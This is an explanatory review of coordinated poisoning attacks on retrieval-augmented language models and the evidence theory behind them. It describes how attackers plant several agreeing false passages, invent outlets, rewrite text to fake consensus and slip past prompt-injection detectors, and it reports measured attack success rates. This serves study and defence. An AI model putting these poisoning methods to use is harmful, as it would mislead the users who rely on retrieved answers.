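# Corroboration across retrieved passages and coordinated poisoning of retrieval-augmented language models

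## Retrieval readers, repeated claims and poisoned passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. This gives the model access to facts that are newer than its training data, or private to one company, without retraining. Search engines that show a written answer above their links use RAG, as do assistants that answer questions about a company's files. RAG also makes the answer depend on whoever wrote the passages. Language models tend to accept a claim that several passages repeat, so a person who wants a model to give a particular false answer can write several passages that all state it.

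### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks a RAG system what year the Tarn Bridge, an invented example, opened. The true answer is 1931. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a RAG system as having a knowledge database, a retriever and a language model. The database, or collection, holds text from sources such as Wikipedia, news sites or company files. The retriever ranks the passages against the question and returns the top k, often five or ten. The language model, called the reader, receives the question and these passages and writes the answer.

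Many retrievers rank by embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. One encoder, f_Q, turns the question Q into such a list, and another, f_T, does the same for each passage T. The score of a passage is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A high score means that the passage is about what the question is about. Truth does not enter into it: a passage with the wrong year for the bridge can score as well as one with the right year.

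Systems pass several passages to the reader because retrievers are imperfect, as Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, explain. More passages raise the chance that at least one contains the answer, and they also let in text that looks relevant and misleads. For the bridge, suppose that k is five and the retriever returns these:

| Rank | Passage | Opening year |
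|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local history website | 1934 |
| 2 | Travel blog | 1934 |
| 3 | County archive catalogue | 1931 |
| 4 | Page on regional engineering | 1934 |
| 5 | Newspaper anniversary article | 1931 |

Both years have corroboration, meaning support from more than one retrieved passage, whether or not the passages are independent. The table omits each passage's origin, the observation or report from which its claim ultimately derives. Copies and rewrites share one origin. One person invented the year 1934 and wrote all three passages that contain it. The archive and the newspaper may also both rely on a single programme from the opening ceremony. The reader receives five passages and usually no information about where their claims came from.

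### What a reader can go by when passages conflict

The reader can give one of the two years, report both, or decline to answer. Whatever it usually does in such cases is in effect a rule, even if nobody chose it. Such conflicts are common. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, cite a measurement that 57 percent of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. They also recall the search engine that in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. That answer was faithful to a retrieved page, but the page was a joke on a forum.

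One thing the reader can fall back on is its own memory, the knowledge it absorbed in training. Memory would have helped with the pizza. It is a poor general remedy, though. On the questions that Pham and Tran used, a Qwen model working without any context was right 43.4 percent of the time and wrong 44.6 percent. They argue further that no fixed preference between memory and context can be right everywhere. Let a correct answer score +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and let π be the share of cases in which the context is right. A rule that ignores π then has the expected score

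S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0),

where S(1) is what the rule scores when every context is right and S(0) what it scores when every context is wrong. Plotted against π this is a straight line, so a rule that does well at one end can do badly at the other. In their tests, methods that mostly followed the context scored between 64 and 72 (on a scale running to 100) when it was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. A method with scores of 70 and −60 does worse than silence once about 54 percent of contexts are wrong. For an obscure bridge the reader may have no memory to consult at all, which leaves the passages themselves.

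Style is one signal a passage carries. Some successors to *PoisonedRAG* attack with a single well-made passage, and in one example from *MIRAGE* (2025), a reader preferred an invented account of a plane crash, with fabricated citations to aviation authorities, to genuine news reporting. The paper attributes this preference to the fake's finer detail. That is an interpretation of one example, but it fits the general problem that forgers can easily invent detail.

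The name of the source is another signal. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts attributed to invented sources. The facts were about fictional entities, so the models could not answer from memory. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Models differ widely in how much they use a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, described two disagreeing sources and then swapped their track records. When asked, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could both name the more reliable source almost every time. The swap moved GPT-6 Sol's choice of answer by 100 percentage points and Qwen's by zero, so a model can evidently recognise a signal without using it.

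Position in the prompt matters less than is often assumed. In controlled tests, Cuconasu and colleagues found the familiar pattern that text near the beginning or end has more influence. A Qwen model's accuracy ranged from 79.0 percent with the relevant passage in second place to 82.7 percent with it last. But with passages from a real retriever, no ordering they tried did significantly better than a random shuffle. They attribute this to useful and misleading passages both ranking near the top, so that a favoured position helps either kind.

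The remaining signal is the number of passages that agree, and on this signal alone 1934 wins, three to two. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. The count does not decide everything. In the *MIRAGE* experiments, an attack with a single planted document still succeeded 63.04 percent of the time when the collection held five correct documents, down from 78.34 percent when it held one. But an attacker who can plant several passages can control the count more directly than any other signal.

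### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the attacks covered here, the attacker picks a question and a target answer, which is the false answer the attacker wants the reader to give. The attacker can add passages to the collection but cannot change the language model, the retriever or the existing passages. Lee and Kim (2026) state the limit on existing passages explicitly in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. Coordinated poisoning means planting several passages that support the same target answer to the same question.

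Studies differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker can neither read the collection nor query the reader. In their black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the retriever either, while in their white-box setting the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a system uses a public retriever. Lee and Kim let the attacker query both the retriever and the reader.

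An attacker can add text without breaking into the system, by posting fake news, setting up a website that a crawler will index, or editing Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. Such an edit alters an existing page, but the attack uses only the new text. An insider can also add a file to a company's collection. Older poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training data, which is much harder when the model comes from a large company.

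In the bridge example, the attacker cannot delete the archive's entry, so they have to plant passages that outrank or outnumber it. Because k is fixed at five, each planted passage that enters the top five also pushes a genuine one out.

### A false claim is not an instruction

An attacker can also hide a command in a retrieved passage. Prompt injection puts text into a model's input that the model may obey as if it came from the user or the operator. For example, the planted text could tell the model to output 1934 whenever anyone asks when the bridge opened. A false claim, such as "the Tarn Bridge opened to traffic in 1934", contains no command. The reader gives the wrong answer because it answers from its passages, as it should.

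Zou and colleagues compared planted claims with planted instructions, using Google's PaLM 2 as the reader. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the claims produced the target answer for 97 percent of questions and the instructions for 62 percent. Much of that gap probably comes from the retriever, since the claims took 96 percent of the five retrieved places and the instructions only 73 percent. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, both kinds of text took nearly every place and the results were close, at 99 percent for claims and 93 percent for instructions.

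Detectors that catch injected instructions can miss passages that only state false facts. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read a question together with its retrieved text and flag instructions that do not fit the user's purpose. It caught 99.4 percent of the malicious cases in its test set and flagged 2.6 percent of the harmless ones. On *PoisonedRAG*'s false passages, its detection rate fell to nearly zero. Rai reports this as a limit of the design, since those passages contain no instructions to find. In experiments in *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), a detector that handled overt injected text well almost never noticed facts altered in place, and adjusting its thresholds did not help. Catching altered facts requires outside knowledge, such as a structured database. Without it, a defender can still examine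 how the passages relate to one another.

### Measuring an attack

Suppose an attacker targets ten questions, the first of which is the bridge question, and plants three passages for each. The reader answers every question twice, once from the clean collection and once from the poisoned one, and k is again five.

| Question | Answer from clean collection | Planted passages in top five | Answer under attack |
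|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 3 | Target |
| 2 | Correct | 3 | Target |
| 3 | Correct | 3 | Target |
| 4 | Correct | 3 | Declines |
| 5 | Correct | 2 | Target |
| 6 | Correct | 2 | Correct |
| 7 | Correct | 2 | Other wrong answer |
| 8 | Other wrong answer | 1 | Other wrong answer |
| 9 | Correct | 0 | Correct |
| 10 | Declines | 0 | Declines |

*Poison occupancy* is the number of the k retrieved passages that the attacker planted. It is 3 for the question about the bridge and averages 1.9 over the ten questions. A question is exposed if its occupancy is at least 1. Eight of the ten questions are exposed, and for four of them the planted passages are a majority of the five retrieved.

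*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the reader gives the target answer, here four of ten, or 40 percent. *Exposure-conditional ASR* counts only the exposed questions, which gives four of eight, or 50 percent. ASR describes the whole system, while exposure-conditional ASR describes how vulnerable the reader is once poisoned passages reach it.

Overall ASR and ASR conditional on exposure can differ widely. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, first placed three planted passages directly among the candidates that the retriever would re-rank. This exposed 94.1 percent of questions, and ASR was 0.547 overall and 0.576 conditional on exposure. When the planted passages instead had to get through an initial keyword search of the full collection, exposure fell to 76.6 percent. Conditional ASR was still 0.513, which implies an overall ASR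 of roughly 0.39. Most of the drop in overall ASR came from planted passages not reaching the reader.

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy when nobody has poisoned anything, here eight of ten. It matters because a defense can lower it. For example, a filter that removes any group of closely similar passages might protect questions 1 to 3 but, when nothing is poisoned, delete the only support for the right answers to 6 and 9. Clean accuracy would then drop to 60 percent, which ASR does not measure.

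The two remaining outcomes are *abstention*, in which the reader declines to answer, and *drift*, in which it gives a wrong answer other than the target. In the table, each accounts for two of the ten questions under attack, alongside four target answers and two correct ones. Lee and Kim show why the distinction is useful. They gave readers six planted passages, two passages that supported the true answer, and two fillers. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same ASR, 21.2 and 21.0 percent, but Qwen abstained on 36.0 percent of questions and drifted on 23.8, whereas GPT-OSS abstained on 19.5 and drifted on 41.0. A user would much prefer Qwen's pattern. Part of the difference is an artefact, because GPT-OSS ran out of its output allowance on 14 to 23 percent of questions and the scoring counted those as drift.

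Abstention and drift are not always caused by the attack. In the table, questions 8 and 10 fail in the same way with and without poison; only the abstention on 4 and the drift on 7 are new. Lee and Kim found abstention or drift on 47 to 66 percent of questions under ordinary attack, but these totals can overstate the damage. For Qwen2.5-72B with one of their retrievers, the two together made up 52.1 percent of answers before the attack and 47.4 percent during it. Comparing each answer under attack with the clean answer to the same question, as Lee and Kim also do, avoids blaming the attack for failures that were already there.

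Scoring rules also differ. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target appears anywhere in the answer, so "some sources give 1931 and others 1934" would count. Li and colleagues use a similar rule that would also count this answer as correct, and about 22 percent of an undefended reader's answers on HotpotQA contained both strings. Lee and Kim require an exact match and put each answer in only one category. ASRs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

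### Manufactured agreement and legitimate disagreement

A reader that follows the majority on the Tarn Bridge answers 1934, even though the majority's claims all come from one person. The first of two problems is therefore that agreement can be manufactured. This can happen without malice. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found near-copies at another outlet for 18.9 percent of 200,000 news articles, mostly because papers share agency stories or owners. When they showed the model phi4 false claims about invented people, it accepted 21 percent after one report and 90 percent after three identical reprints. An attacker can even claim a consensus within a single passage. *ToxicRAG* (2026) includes a prompt for revising poisoned text to emphasize that multiple authorities agree.

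The second problem is that passages can disagree for legitimate reasons. Schuster and colleagues list ambiguous names and outdated documents, along with false information, as causes of conflict between passages. Suppose there are two Tarn Bridges in different counties, one from 1931 and one from 1934. The retriever could return the same five passages, with three giving one date and two giving the other, and all five could be true. A reader that picked the majority date would hide the other valid answer, while a filter that removed the three similar passages as a suspected campaign would hide the majority date.

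## What agreement between passages is worth as evidence

Three passages give 1934 as the year the Tarn Bridge opened, and two give 1931. The weight of the extra passage depends on how all five came to be written. Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the agreement is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. We can use probability theory to calculate that support in each case.

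### Independent reports and copies

Suppose that a claim is either true or false, and that a report on it is right 65 percent of the time in both cases. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For a report that supports the claim, it is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the odds start even, one such report raises them to about 1.86 to 1, a probability of 0.65.

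Reports are independent here if their errors are unrelated, given whether the claim is true. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so k agreeing reports give odds of (0.65/0.35)^k. Three reports give odds of 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 0.865, and five give 22 to 1, or about 0.957. A verbatim copy agrees with its original whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. One report and four copies of it therefore give a probability of 0.65, the same as the report alone.

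A conflicting report divides the odds. If 1934 and 1931 are the only candidates and all five bridge passages are independent, two reports on each side cancel, leaving one for 1934 and a belief of only 0.65 in that year. If the three passages for 1934 count as one report, while the archive and the newspaper are independent, belief is 0.65 for 1931 instead. If the archive and the newspaper also both took their date from the ceremony programme, they too count as one report, and the passages favour neither year.

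Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers than when there is only one. Suppose there are eleven candidate years, all equally likely at first, and a mistaken report is equally likely to give any of the ten wrong ones. A single report still has a 0.65 probability of being right. If two independent reports agree, the probability rises to 0.97, compared with 0.78 when there are only two candidates, because two independent mistakes will seldom give the same wrong year. Planted passages agree on one wrong year by design, so a reader who assumes they are independent will see very strong evidence for it.

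### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 65 percent of the time, the majority is right about 72 percent of the time with three voters, 76 percent with five, and more than 99 percent with 101.

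These figures are averages over every way the vote could split. Once the votes are known, the probability that the majority is right depends on the margin. For a three-to-two split among such voters, it is only 0.65.

The weak premise is independence. Voters who never influence one another can still err together because they share evidence, concepts or circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. For example, two journalists who have never met can repeat the same mistaken press release. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analysed juries in which every vote depends on one shared body of evidence. As such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1 and does not depend on the number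 of jurors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why looking only at cases with the same common causes, which might restore independence, tends to undermine the other premise, competence. Jurors are usually right in cases with honest witnesses, but in cases with convincing liars jurors may be wrong more often than right, and then a larger jury makes a wrong verdict more likely. Poisoned questions are cases of the second kind. Retrieved passages may be right 65 percent of the time over all questions and still be mostly wrong on the few that somebody has targeted.

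### Reports that are partly dependent

Most related passages are neither independent nor exact copies. Two reporters at the same press conference share whatever the speaker got wrong, but each can also mishear. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed, with equal variance v and the same correlation ρ between every pair, that number is

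k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The formula comes from setting the error variance of the average of k such estimates, v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, equal to that of the average of n independent estimates, v/n, and solving for n. The k reports are worth k independent ones when ρ is 0 and only one when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, n stays below 1/ρ however many reports there are. With ρ at 0.3, five reports are worth 2.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.3, and the limit is 3.33.

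A claim that is simply true or false needs a different calculation, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) provide in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their model, a source forms a reading of the truth that is right with probability a. It then issues three reports, each of which independently flips the reading with probability e. They define dependence as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source, and choose a and e so that dependence varies from 0 to 1 while each report stays right 65 percent of the time. The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, in units of one independent report. The last column converts each weight w into a probability by starting from even odds and multiplying them by (0.65/0.35)^w.

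| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total weight | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.650 |

Even mild dependence removes most of the value of a third agreeing passage. At a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing passages from one source weigh less than two from independent sources. If this were true of the passages on the bridge, the two for 1931 would slightly outweigh the three for 1934, by about 0.55 to 0.45.

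For three reports, the formula for numerical estimates gives weights of 1.875 and 1.364, fairly close to the exact values of 1.702 and 1.274. For long runs of reports, it gives far too much weight. In the model of Shao and colleagues, even unlimited reports from one source can at best reveal the source's own reading, which is right 74.9 percent of the time at a dependence of 0.3. Together they are therefore worth at most about 1.77 independent reports, and the first three are already worth nearly that much. The formula's limit at the same correlation is 3.33.

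Counting each source exactly once is also a mistake, unless its reports are copies. Shao and colleagues measured the error of simple counting rules as the average squared difference between each rule's probability and the exact probability. At a dependence of 0.3, treating all reports as independent had an error of 0.0092, while keeping only the first report from each source had an error of 0.0235. At 0.6, treating them as independent was worse, with an error of 0.0209 compared with 0.0117 for keeping only the first. Counting the majority of each source's three reports as one report did better than both, with errors of 0.0052 at 0.3 and 0.0012 at 0.6. Under this rule, a stray error in the first report does not decide the source's vote.

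### When someone may be running a campaign

The calculations so far leave out the attacker. Suppose that whenever the claim is false, there is a probability c that an attacker fills all k retrieved places with passages supporting it. Unanimous support then has probability at least c if the claim is false and at most 1 if it is true, so the likelihood ratio from agreement cannot exceed 1/c, whatever k is and however reliable honest sources are. With c = 0.05 and even prior odds, the odds cannot rise above 20 to 1, so the probability that the claim is true cannot exceed 20/21, or about 0.952.

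The illustration assumes that a campaign fills every place and that the reader has only the agreement as evidence, with no way to tell planted passages from honest ones. The figure of 0.05 is assumed rather than measured, and the right value surely differs between questions, since many people gain from false claims about a product or a rival while few would gain from misdating a bridge. With c at 0.001 the ceiling is 0.999, and with c at 0.2 it is 0.833.

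Belief reaches the ceiling only if honest sources always agree on a true claim. Five sources that are each right 65 percent of the time all support a true claim in only 12 percent of cases, so long runs of agreement start to suggest a campaign. The last column below includes the 5 percent chance of a campaign and assumes that nobody campaigns for true claims.

| Agreeing passages | All copies of one | Independent | Independent unless there is a campaign |
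|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.865 | 0.752 |
| 5 | 0.650 | 0.957 | 0.678 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.987 | 0.492 |

Seven passages that all agree are worse evidence than no passages. The fall depends on honest sources being this unreliable and on c staying the same as k grows. But an attacker who can fill three places may be unable to fill seven, which would lower c for larger k and raise the ceiling.

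Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police line-ups. From eyewitness experiments, they estimated that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They then assumed that a small share of line-ups are biased, and that 90 percent of witnesses in those line-ups choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is one half, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 percent, however many witnesses agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty.

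A biased line-up is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so in the line-up model a long run of unanimous identifications brings belief in guilt back to one half. If a poisoning campaign would support only false claims, unanimous passages can push belief in a claim below one half. Both models also show why some disagreement can be reassuring. Under the illustration's assumptions, a single genuine dissenting passage rules out a campaign that supplies every retrieved passage, though an attacker who knew this could plant a dissenting passage too.

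### Forged identities

This problem arose in computer security well before it arose in language models. Peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work without a central server, protect themselves against hostile members by giving the same task to several machines. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur observed that this works only if the machines are really different, because one attacker who presents many identities can receive every copy of the task. He called this a Sybil attack and argued that large networks cannot prevent it without some trusted authority to certify identities.

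Without an authority, a network can test newcomers by setting a task that uses up resources, such as a hard computational puzzle. Douceur proved that this has limits. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the network does not test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not help either, because enough forged identities can vouch for all the rest.

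Retrieval is closely comparable, with passages as the identities and their writers as the machines. A collection that anyone can add to seldom tests whether two pages have different authors, and writing another page takes little effort. Forged pages can also cite one another, which is a form of vouching. But certifying authors would solve only part of the problem, because three honest people may all take their claim from the same mistaken ceremony programme.

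### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Database researchers met this problem without an attacker when they merged conflicting records from many websites, a task they call truth discovery, because websites often copy from each other without saying so. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), showed how to detect copying from the data alone. Their main idea is that a shared error suggests copying, since there are many ways to be wrong and independent sources are unlikely to choose the same one. Agreement on a true value says little about copying because accurate sources would agree on it anyway.

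For a test on real data, they assumed that an independent source is wrong 20 percent of the time, that its error is equally likely to be any of 100 false values, and that a copier copies 80 percent of its entries. Under these settings, two independent sources give the same false value with probability 0.2²/100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 400 times as high. The probability that both give the true value is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.77 if one copies from the other, a ratio of only 1.2.

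Detecting copying and identifying false values each depend on the other, so Dong and colleagues' algorithm alternates between them. It estimates which sources depend on each other, counts votes with copied ones discounted, uses the winning values to revise its estimates of dependence, and repeats until the answers settle. The discount is partial when copying is uncertain, so if three sources agree and each pair has a 40 percent chance of dependence, their votes count as 2.08. In an example with five sources on the employers of five researchers, two sources copy from a third and add some errors of their own. A plain majority vote gets two of the five employers right. The algorithm gets four right, and all five when it also weights sources by their estimated accuracy.

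The test on real data used author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookstores. On 100 books whose author lists had been checked against the covers, plain voting gave the right authors for 71 percent. Discounting copies raised this to 83 percent, adding source accuracy raised it to 87 percent, and treating similar author lists as partial support for each other raised it to 89 percent.

Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate falsifiers against 25 ordinary sources, of which only five were independent. A thousand falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not change any value. But six were enough when each copied only half its entries and filled in the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when the source they copied was right about everything except the target. Falsifying five values at once this way took more than 700 falsifiers.

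The method needs a long record for each source, which a reader doesn't have. It gets perhaps five passages about one question, some from sites that may never appear in its input again. The three passages for 1934 give the same value, and nothing in them shows whether that value is a shared error. The simulation also gives little reason to expect the method to work against the attack that matters most here, because an attacker who wants one false answer is in the same position as the four careful falsifiers.

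### Counting reports and counting origins

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, carries the Sybil idea over from identities to information. Let Θ be the fact in question, R the reports already in hand and Z a new report. Z is an epistemic Sybil if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In words, someone who already has R learns nothing more about Θ from Z. The definition does not mention wording or authorship. A fluent article by a new author can be an epistemic Sybil, while a report that repeats an earlier one word for word need not be, if its author checked the fact separately.

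No rule that uses only the text of two agreeing reports can always assign the right confidence to their claim. If each report is right 70 percent of the time, confidence should be 0.700 when the second is a copy of the first and about 0.845 when it is independent. When the text is the same in both cases, the rule must give the same answer, which will be off by at least 0.072 in at least one of them. A rule that never raises confidence because of a copy must therefore sometimes ignore independent confirmation. Textual similarity can still be a useful clue to copying, but it is not always conclusive.

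Bara also proves that reports derived only from a body of evidence cannot together contain more information about the fact than that evidence does. They can still be worth more than the first report alone, because a second reading of the evidence may recover information that the first missed. This is the partial dependence described above, and any error in the original evidence limits how reliable the reports can be together.

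To test how much the distinction matters, Bara had a small language model read short memos about invented companies and estimate each company's revenue. The memos were somewhat wrong about the revenue, and the model added errors of its own. Bara then combined the estimates with one formula that treated them as independent and another that allowed for their shared origin. Each formula gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. With a single estimate, the range contained it 94.0 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range from the independence formula contained it only 26.3 percent of the time. The range from the other formula contained it between 85 and 94 percent of the time across all the numbers of estimates tested.

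When Bara kept the number of estimates at 16 and raised the number of separate memos from 1 to 16, the independence formula improved from 40.0 to 92.7 percent, and the two formulas became indistinguishable. The number of estimates alone therefore did not explain the independence formula's poor result with a single memo. The formula that allowed for shared origins also fell somewhat short with a single memo, because it treated the model's reading errors as independent when they were strongly correlated, at about 0.72. Asking the same model to read the same memo again therefore removes only part of the error.

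A further experiment varied the wording of reports and the number of their origins separately, then grouped the reports by textual similarity. Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of true origins shifted it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from no change. The experiment tested only one grouping method on artificial documents, but it shows that a filter for similar text can respond to wording and fail to measure the number of origins.

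Records of where each passage came from would help, though Bara notes that they also have limits. They can show that two passages share an origin, but they cannot prove that passages with different recorded origins are independent, because the records may omit a common cause. A shared origin also does not by itself determine how much a second passage adds as evidence. And the records may be false, since whoever invented the year 1934 can just as easily invent three separate origins for it.

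## How language models weigh repeated claims

Language models have no built-in mechanism for discounting copies or partly dependent reports. Researchers test how models treat repeated claims by varying the number, wording and stated origin of the reports in a prompt and recording how the answers change. The experiments below used models as released, without further training on conflicting passages.

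### Siding with the larger body of evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked a model questions without giving it any passages, and kept its answers and the background it wrote to support them. They then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer to each question. They discarded passages that did not clearly support the intended answer, and questions on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background. In the test, the model saw passages for both answers and chose between its remembered answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

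The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the remembered answer, excluding "uncertain" responses. The questions come from PopQA, which covers people, places and works.

| Passages for remembered answer | Passages for rival answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

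Both models mostly gave the answer supported by more passages, but the count alone did not explain their answers. GPT-4 was evenly split when the rival answer had twice as many passages. Adding one passage to each side also moved both models towards the remembered answer, although the proportions stayed the same. Xie and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits what one already believes, which they think grows with the amount of such evidence. But on a second set of true-or-false questions, the same addition changed neither model's figure by more than about a point. The added passages were also new text, some of it from Wikipedia, so the kind of text changed along with the number of passages.

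### Identical reports from different newspapers

Metales and colleagues tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people, so memory could not influence the answers. The models were Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, phi4 with 14 billion, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed one-sentence reports under the names of invented newspapers and asked whether the claim was true or false. In one example, the *Metro Tribune*, *Riverside News* and *Daily Courier* all reported, in the same words, that Ta Tasken was born in Lima.

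The table gives the percentage of claims accepted in eight of the nine conditions. In the ninth, which had no reports, no model accepted more than 1 percent. The note in the last two rows stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| 3 identical | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
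| 5 identical | 55 | 78 | 100 | 86 |
| 10 identical | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| 3 in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 identical, among 7 on other subjects | 40 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 identical, with note | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| 10 identical, with note | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |

Going from one report to three copies changed 52 of Llama's 80 answers from "false" to "true", and 55 of phi4's. No answer changed in the other direction. The share of claims phi4 accepted rose from 21 to 90 percent, but its confidence in a typical claim may have risen by much less. The models always gave their most likely answer, so a modest rise in confidence can change many answers at once if it carries them past the same threshold. An attacker, though, mainly needs the answer to change. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they had little information besides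 the reports.

Identical wording is weak evidence of copying when a report is only one sentence long. Two reporters who separately looked up a birthplace could easily write the same sentence, so a model can reasonably believe a claim somewhat more after three such reports. This is no longer reasonable once a note identifies the reports as reprints. Llama and phi4 failed this clearer test, since the note did not significantly change how many claims either model accepted after three copies.

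Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three reprints of a story are only as much evidence as the story itself, so Pro should have accepted about 64 percent of claims, as it did with a single report. With the note it accepted none, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. It apparently took the note as a warning about the claim instead of counting the reprints as one report. Flash responded strongly only when there were ten copies.

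A forced choice between true and false can also hide a shift from doubt to acceptance caused by copies. With only those two options, Pro's rise from 64 to 76 percent was not statistically significant, because 22 answers changed to true and 12 changed away from it. When Metales and colleagues added "unsure" as a third option, Pro answered "true" to 11 percent of claims after one report, 59 percent after three copies and 100 percent after three reports in different words. With the same three options, phi4's rate rose from 33 percent after one report to 96 percent after three copies.

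Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. This is consistent with the argument that many matching reports suggest a campaign, but the experiment does not establish that suspicion caused the drop. Llama's acceptance fell just as far when seven unrelated reports surrounded three copies, so the longer prompt alone may explain its drop. Length does not explain phi4's drop. Some of phi4's answers to long lists of reports reached the output limit before giving a verdict, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate with ten copies only from 50 to 61 percent.

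### Outlets, wording and stated origin

Metales and colleagues then varied what the prompt implied about where three reports came from, using the same 80 claims.

| Three reports | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Identical, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Identical, false note that they are independent | 75 | 84 | 95 | 69 |
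| Identical, table listing one original source for all | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Different words, note that they are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |
| Identical, from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69 | 55 | 100 | 50 |

Repetition swayed Llama's answers only when the reports carried different outlet names. Three copies from one newspaper did so no more often than a single report. Repetition and the variety of outlets both affected phi4's answers, while Pro responded mainly to varied wording. None of these features shows that anyone checked the claim independently, and all of them are easy to fake. An attacker can invent three newspapers and have a language model write a different article for each.

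A note describing the copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model, but a note describing differently worded reports as rewrites of one story cut Pro's acceptance from 100 to 36 percent. This asymmetry helps to keep out false claims, but a mistaken note about shared origin could also lead Pro to reject a true claim that several reporters had checked. A table of sources, with no instruction about how to use it, worked better than the note about shared origin on Llama and Flash and about as well on Pro. Neither affected phi4.

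Well-known outlet names did not make the reports more persuasive, even though Schuster and colleagues found that most models prefer institutional sources when sources conflict. In this test, no source disagreed, and the invented outlets were newspapers too. The famous names lowered phi4's and Pro's acceptance of identical reports, but not of differently worded ones. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival agencies may look suspicious.

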